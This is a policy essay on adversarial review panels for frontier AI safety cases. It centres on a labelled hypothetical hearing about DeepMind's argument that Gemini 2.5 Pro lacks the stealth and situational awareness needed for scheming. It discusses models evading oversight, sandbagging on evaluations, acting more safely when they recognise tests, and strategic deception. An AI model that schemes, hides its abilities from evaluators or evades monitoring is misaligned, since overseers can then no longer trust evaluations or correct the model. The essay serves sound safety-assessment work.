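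A member who disagrees should publish a dissent that names the disputed claim and the evidence behind the disagreement. If M later causes an incident, the dissent will show whether the panel missed the danger or saw it and misjudged it. The panel should word its conditions just as precisely so that an auditor can check them. For example, it should write "review every attempt to reach an industrial control system within one hour" rather than "improve monitoring", which is impossible to enforce. The panel should publish all of this on the day of the decision, with secret details in a closed annex.

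Both the developer and the challenger should be able to appeal to a different panel. If only the developer could appeal, panel members who dislike being overturned would have a reason to approve doubtful models. An appeal should allege unfair procedure, a clear factual mistake or a ruling that the evidence can't support. New evidence should go back to the original panel, which already knows the case. M should not be released while an appeal against its approval is pending. These appeals should have a short deadline so that the challenger can't use them just to delay the release.

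Reopening a decision needs a lower threshold than appealing it. Anyone should be able to request it by presenting new information that, if true, would change the ruling on a necessary claim. If the developer concealed that information, the approval should lapse until the panel has ruled again.

### A negative finding without power to stop the developer

An auditor's rejection is only advice unless a law or contract makes it binding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power over evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

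A contract signed before the audit begins can give the auditor's ruling some force without new legislation. The developer could promise not to release M for 30 days after a rejection and, if it then goes ahead, to publish a reply to each failed claim, signed by a named executive. The regulator would receive the ruling at once, and so could insurers and large customers, who can refuse to do business with the developer. A company is more likely to accept these terms before it knows the result. It could still break the contract, but the breach would be visible, and its board, staff and investors could hold it against the company.

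The lack of power can also distort the ruling. A panel that expects the developer to release M anyway may be tempted to approve it with conditions, hoping the developer will at least follow those. Readers would then see an approval that the panel didn't believe in. It is better to reject the case plainly and separately list the measures that would most reduce the risk if the developer ignores the ruling. The list might start with keeping M away from industrial control systems and telling power companies which weaknesses it was looking for.

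## A worked hearing on a published safety case

A panel could run the same procedure on a real safety case. In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the abilities it would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The outside review that Barrett and colleagues published in April 2026 can serve as the challenger's brief.

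The safety case, the review and DeepMind's later documents are real. The hearing is hypothetical, and DeepMind did not give the answers attributed to it there.

### DeepMind's argument

The top claim is that the model, in its stated deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". By arguing this, DeepMind avoids the harder task of proving that Gemini's aims are good.

The top claim follows if both branches of the argument are true. The first branch is that a misaligned model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. The other is stealth, the ability to get around oversight as well as the most skilled humans can. The second branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

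| Sub-claim | DeepMind's support |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | "Expert consensus", with two cited works |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and AI would face similar oversight |
| The model lacks that level of stealth | Five tests, with some human scores for comparison |
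| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven tests |

In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a forbidden goal without raising suspicion. In one, it plays a customer-support agent who could work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. The awareness tests often require the model to notice that its own set-up is limiting its performance, for example because a setting caps its answers at a shorter length than the task needs.

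Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the two most direct tests of concealment and on most of the awareness tests. The results were less reassuring in a test of influence over human decisions, where current models swayed people without detection 35 to 56% of the time.

DeepMind itself listed several defeaters for this evidence, called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and released the tests for others to use. It expected the case to cover immediate successors for about four months.

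### What the outside reviewers did and found

The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases. The author must justify each step from evidence to claim, and reviewers then search for defeaters. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so its favourable assessment is not independent evidence that the method works.

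The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the intended top claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR had much closer contact with Anthropic for its 2025 review.

Many of the problems Barrett and colleagues found concern what the safety case covers. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the system included tools, memory and monitoring or only the model, and whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or intended it as research.

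They also built three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The first is directed at the tests and the second at the reliance on human oversight. The third is that product tests are never enough in safety-critical industries, because they don't show whether the company controls later changes, protects the testing system from tampering or lets safety staff overrule commercial pressure.

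In total, the reviewers listed 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already noted ten.

It is hard to tell how much the structured method added. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down initial doubts, and together they noticed many of the problems that the later work developed. Reviewers with more experience noticed more. The structured work turned those doubts into objections that DeepMind could answer, by checking what the cited works supported, comparing the tests with one another and tracing particular routes to harm. It also missed things. When the reviewers returned to their first notes, they found four significant points that they had not developed:

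- The case is about whether the model can scheme, not how likely it is to do so.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although the ability may be partial.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The reliance on oversight makes it partly a "control" argument, which Barrett and colleagues described in 2025 as one where a system could cause harm but something stops it.

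An auditor should therefore keep the first impressions and recheck them at the end. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers form their own view of the routes to harm and the weakest claims before reading the developer's. They want developers to supply a description of the whole system, a log of hazards and details of oversight. The company should be the named author, because it takes responsibility for the decision and individual employees may find public criticism uncomfortable.

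### How DeepMind has used the argument since

Barrett and colleagues judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind could fairly object that this standard is harsh for a research paper, but its later documents weaken that objection.

In November 2025 DeepMind applied the same argument to a newer model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that the model solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found the model substantially inclined towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model had too little stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind was therefore using the argument to interpret a worrying result about a model it was about to release.

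At that time DeepMind still treated this approach as a supplement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The next edition (2026) makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" level. When a model reaches it, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. DeepMind requires a safety case only at its higher "critical" levels, so a model could reach the tracked level without a new safety case.

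This is the closest thing to a reply in DeepMind's later documents, but it appeared on 17 April, six days before the review. The company may have seen the draft by then, though Barrett and colleagues do not report any comments from DeepMind.

The new framework addresses some of the reviewers' concerns, since it covers internal use and has rules for reassessing later versions of a model. Those rules depend mainly on what a new version can do, but the reviewers also wanted a reassessment when the same model gets new users or tools. DeepMind still accepts the risk from a model below all its thresholds because it expects the model to lack the necessary abilities, so the first branch of the argument matters as much as before.

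Outsiders have also had less to check. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complains that DeepMind only briefly summarized its frontier safety tests on the next model.

### Constructed hearing: does severe harm require situational awareness?

The panel must decide whether staff throughout Google may use Gemini 2.5 Pro. It adopts the reviewers' definition of severe harm, and DeepMind bears the burden of proof.

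DeepMind cites Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report, which describes a model that deceives its overseers because it understands its own training. It also cites Richard Ngo and colleagues, who argue that situational awareness makes such deception possible.

The challenger answers that Cotra's report supports the narrower claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, and that it sets no minimum level of awareness. Ngo and colleagues also discuss failures that need no awareness, such as a model exploiting a flaw in how its developers reward it. The challenger adds one of the reviewers' scenarios, in which an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access to live systems, a colleague approves its faulty change, and cloud services used by hospitals and airlines go down. Awareness might make this more likely, but the reviewers did not consider it necessary.

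DeepMind's best answer is that the coding example is an accident, not scheming, because a model can hardly deceive its overseers if it has no idea they exist. Limiting the top claim to severe harm through scheming would therefore deal with the example. This is a good answer, but it gives up much of the published claim. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims.

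The narrower claim also has a problem, because a model that can't work out its situation may still get the facts from its instructions, memory or tools. A document that analyzes each route to harm would settle this by showing what information and access each team gives the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies the same gap in the inability argument. The example safety case it discusses closes the gap by dividing the argument by route and adding controls.

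**The top claim is rejected as worded.** The narrower claim about scheming is undetermined. DeepMind must rewrite the top claim, supply the analysis of routes, and cover accidents in a separate case before it asks again for company-wide use.

### Constructed hearing: does severe harm require top human-level stealth?

DeepMind compares the model to an employee. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause it.

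The challenger presents two incidents from the review that caused large losses without requiring great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the losses exceeded $460 million.

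DeepMind replies that the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, so they don't show how much stealth a saboteur would need. It also points out that Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both points are right, but CrowdStrike still counts against the broad claim because it shows that ordinary controls can let through a change that causes severe harm.

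Société Générale is a better example for the challenger, though the reviewers mention it only in an appendix. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. DeepMind could answer that he must have been exceptionally skilled, but if everyone who succeeds counts as exceptionally skilled, no example could contradict the claim.

DeepMind had also conceded that the comparison with employees is imperfect. An AI system can act faster than a person, has more opportunities to cause harm and may face weaker oversight because close supervision is expensive. DeepMind's own framework sets the threshold at the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which seems considerably easier than matching the most skilled humans.

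DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" for this claim, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, so the panel needs to see them. It also needs records of how well Google's reviewers and monitoring systems catch harmful changes under realistic conditions.

**The claim is rejected.** Stealth would probably help a misaligned model, but the evidence does not show that the model must be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind must describe its oversight, measure how well it works and use the results to set the required level of stealth.

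### Constructed hearing: does the model lack these abilities?

DeepMind presents its sixteen tests. The challenger replies that nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing: whether the model notices that it must change a setting to finish its task. The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without awareness fails every test, and a model with awareness fails each distinct kind of test half the time. If all eleven tests were independent, the aware model would fail all of them one time in 2,048. If there were only three kinds, it would fail them all one time in eight. Counting passes can mislead for the same reason, because a model that solves three of the eleven may have shown one ability three times or each of the three abilities once.

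The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others were weak evidence against it. DeepMind ran the tests mainly on the model alone, although tools and memory can increase what a deployed system can do.

Gemini may also have held back on the tests. DeepMind could answer that a model must recognise a test to hold back on it, and that Gemini failed the awareness tests. That answer is circular, because Gemini may have held back on the awareness tests too. The challenger can cite later evidence from *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* that Gemini models recognise some simulated scenarios as tests and typically act more safely when they do. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of those scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more aggressive tester.

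A better answer is to let the challenger rerun the tests, which DeepMind has released, with stronger tools and read the model's written reasoning for signs of holding back. DeepMind rated 99.85% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts as informative about the model's output. That suggests the method is practical, but the result is for a later model and does not show that anyone searched for such signs. The missing evidence is therefore the full set of transcripts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked against the test register, and results for the complete system that staff would use.

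The panel must also decide whether it is enough for the model to lack one of the two abilities. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both, because staff or software might supply part of a missing ability. If the panel is 80% confident that each ability is absent, and the two are independent, it should be 96% confident that at least one is absent but only 64% confident that both are.

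**The ruling is that the claim is weakened.** Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but this is weak evidence that the model would lack them in use. The reviewers reached the same judgement.

The panel therefore rejects the top claim. It allows one named DeepMind team to use the model for 60 days, with no access to live Google services or to the code that monitors AI systems, once DeepMind has demonstrated that these limits work.

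### The same claims with only DeepMind in the room

A one-sided panel would have DeepMind's paper but not the review. The middle column below assumes the panel takes DeepMind's ten acknowledged defeaters seriously and finds no others. The last column assumes DeepMind left those ten out of its paper.

| Claim | Both sides heard | DeepMind alone, with its defeaters | DeepMind alone, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
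| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Rejected as worded | Accepted | Accepted |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Rejected | Undetermined | Accepted |
| The model lacks at least one of these abilities | Weakened | Weakened | Accepted |
| Top claim | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The differences follow from what DeepMind had disclosed. Five of its ten defeaters concern the comparison with human employees and five concern the tests, so a panel would doubt both even without a challenger. DeepMind had noted none of the reviewers' objections to the claim about situational awareness, so the ruling on that claim changes completely.

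When DeepMind is candid, the panel reaches the same final verdict with or without a challenger, but it sets different conditions. A one-sided panel would mostly ask for better tests. If DeepMind returned with tests proving that the model lacked situational awareness, that panel would approve, because it had already accepted the first branch of the argument, that severe harm requires this ability. A two-sided panel would still refuse, because better tests can't repair that branch. If it were only 60% confident in the branch, even perfect tests would leave its confidence in the whole argument at 60%.

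If DeepMind had left out those ten points, every ruling would have gone its way.

The reviewers had many doubts after one reading, so an experienced panel would do better than this comparison assumes. But the reviewers had just studied the method and were looking for flaws, which is closer to a challenger's job than a judge's.

### A checklist for the panel's chair

| When | Question | If the answer is no |
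|---|---|---|
| Before the hearing | Has the developer named the decision, the users and the whole system, including tools, memory and oversight? | Return the case |
| | Does the case define the harm in numbers? | Return the case, or have the regulator set a threshold |
| | Has each panel member listed routes to harm before reading the developer's list? | Do this before opening the case |
| | Do the cited tests match the test register, and does the challenger have the transcripts? | Stop the clock |
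| | Has someone checked that the cited works support the claims? | Ask the challenger to check the most important ones |
| | Have both sides named the weakest claim? | Get both answers in writing before either side sees the other's |
| At the hearing | Has the panel heard the evidence, the defeater and the developer's best answer on each disputed claim? | Keep that claim open |
| | Do the tests measure different things? | Count the distinct kinds, not the total |
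| | Would the argument hold if every test result were perfect? | Ask for a better argument before more tests |
| | Do both sides' examples meet the definition of harm? | Discount those that don't |
| | Does everyone know which missing document could settle each dispute? | Name it and order the developer to produce it |
| In the ruling | Has the panel ruled on the top claim as well as each sub-claim? | Vote again |
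| | Does every condition have an owner, a deadline and a way to check it? | Rewrite it |
| | Does the ruling list the changes to the model, its users or its tools that would end the approval? | Add them before signing |
| | Has the panel noted which rulings would change without the challenger's evidence? | Compare them and publish the differences |
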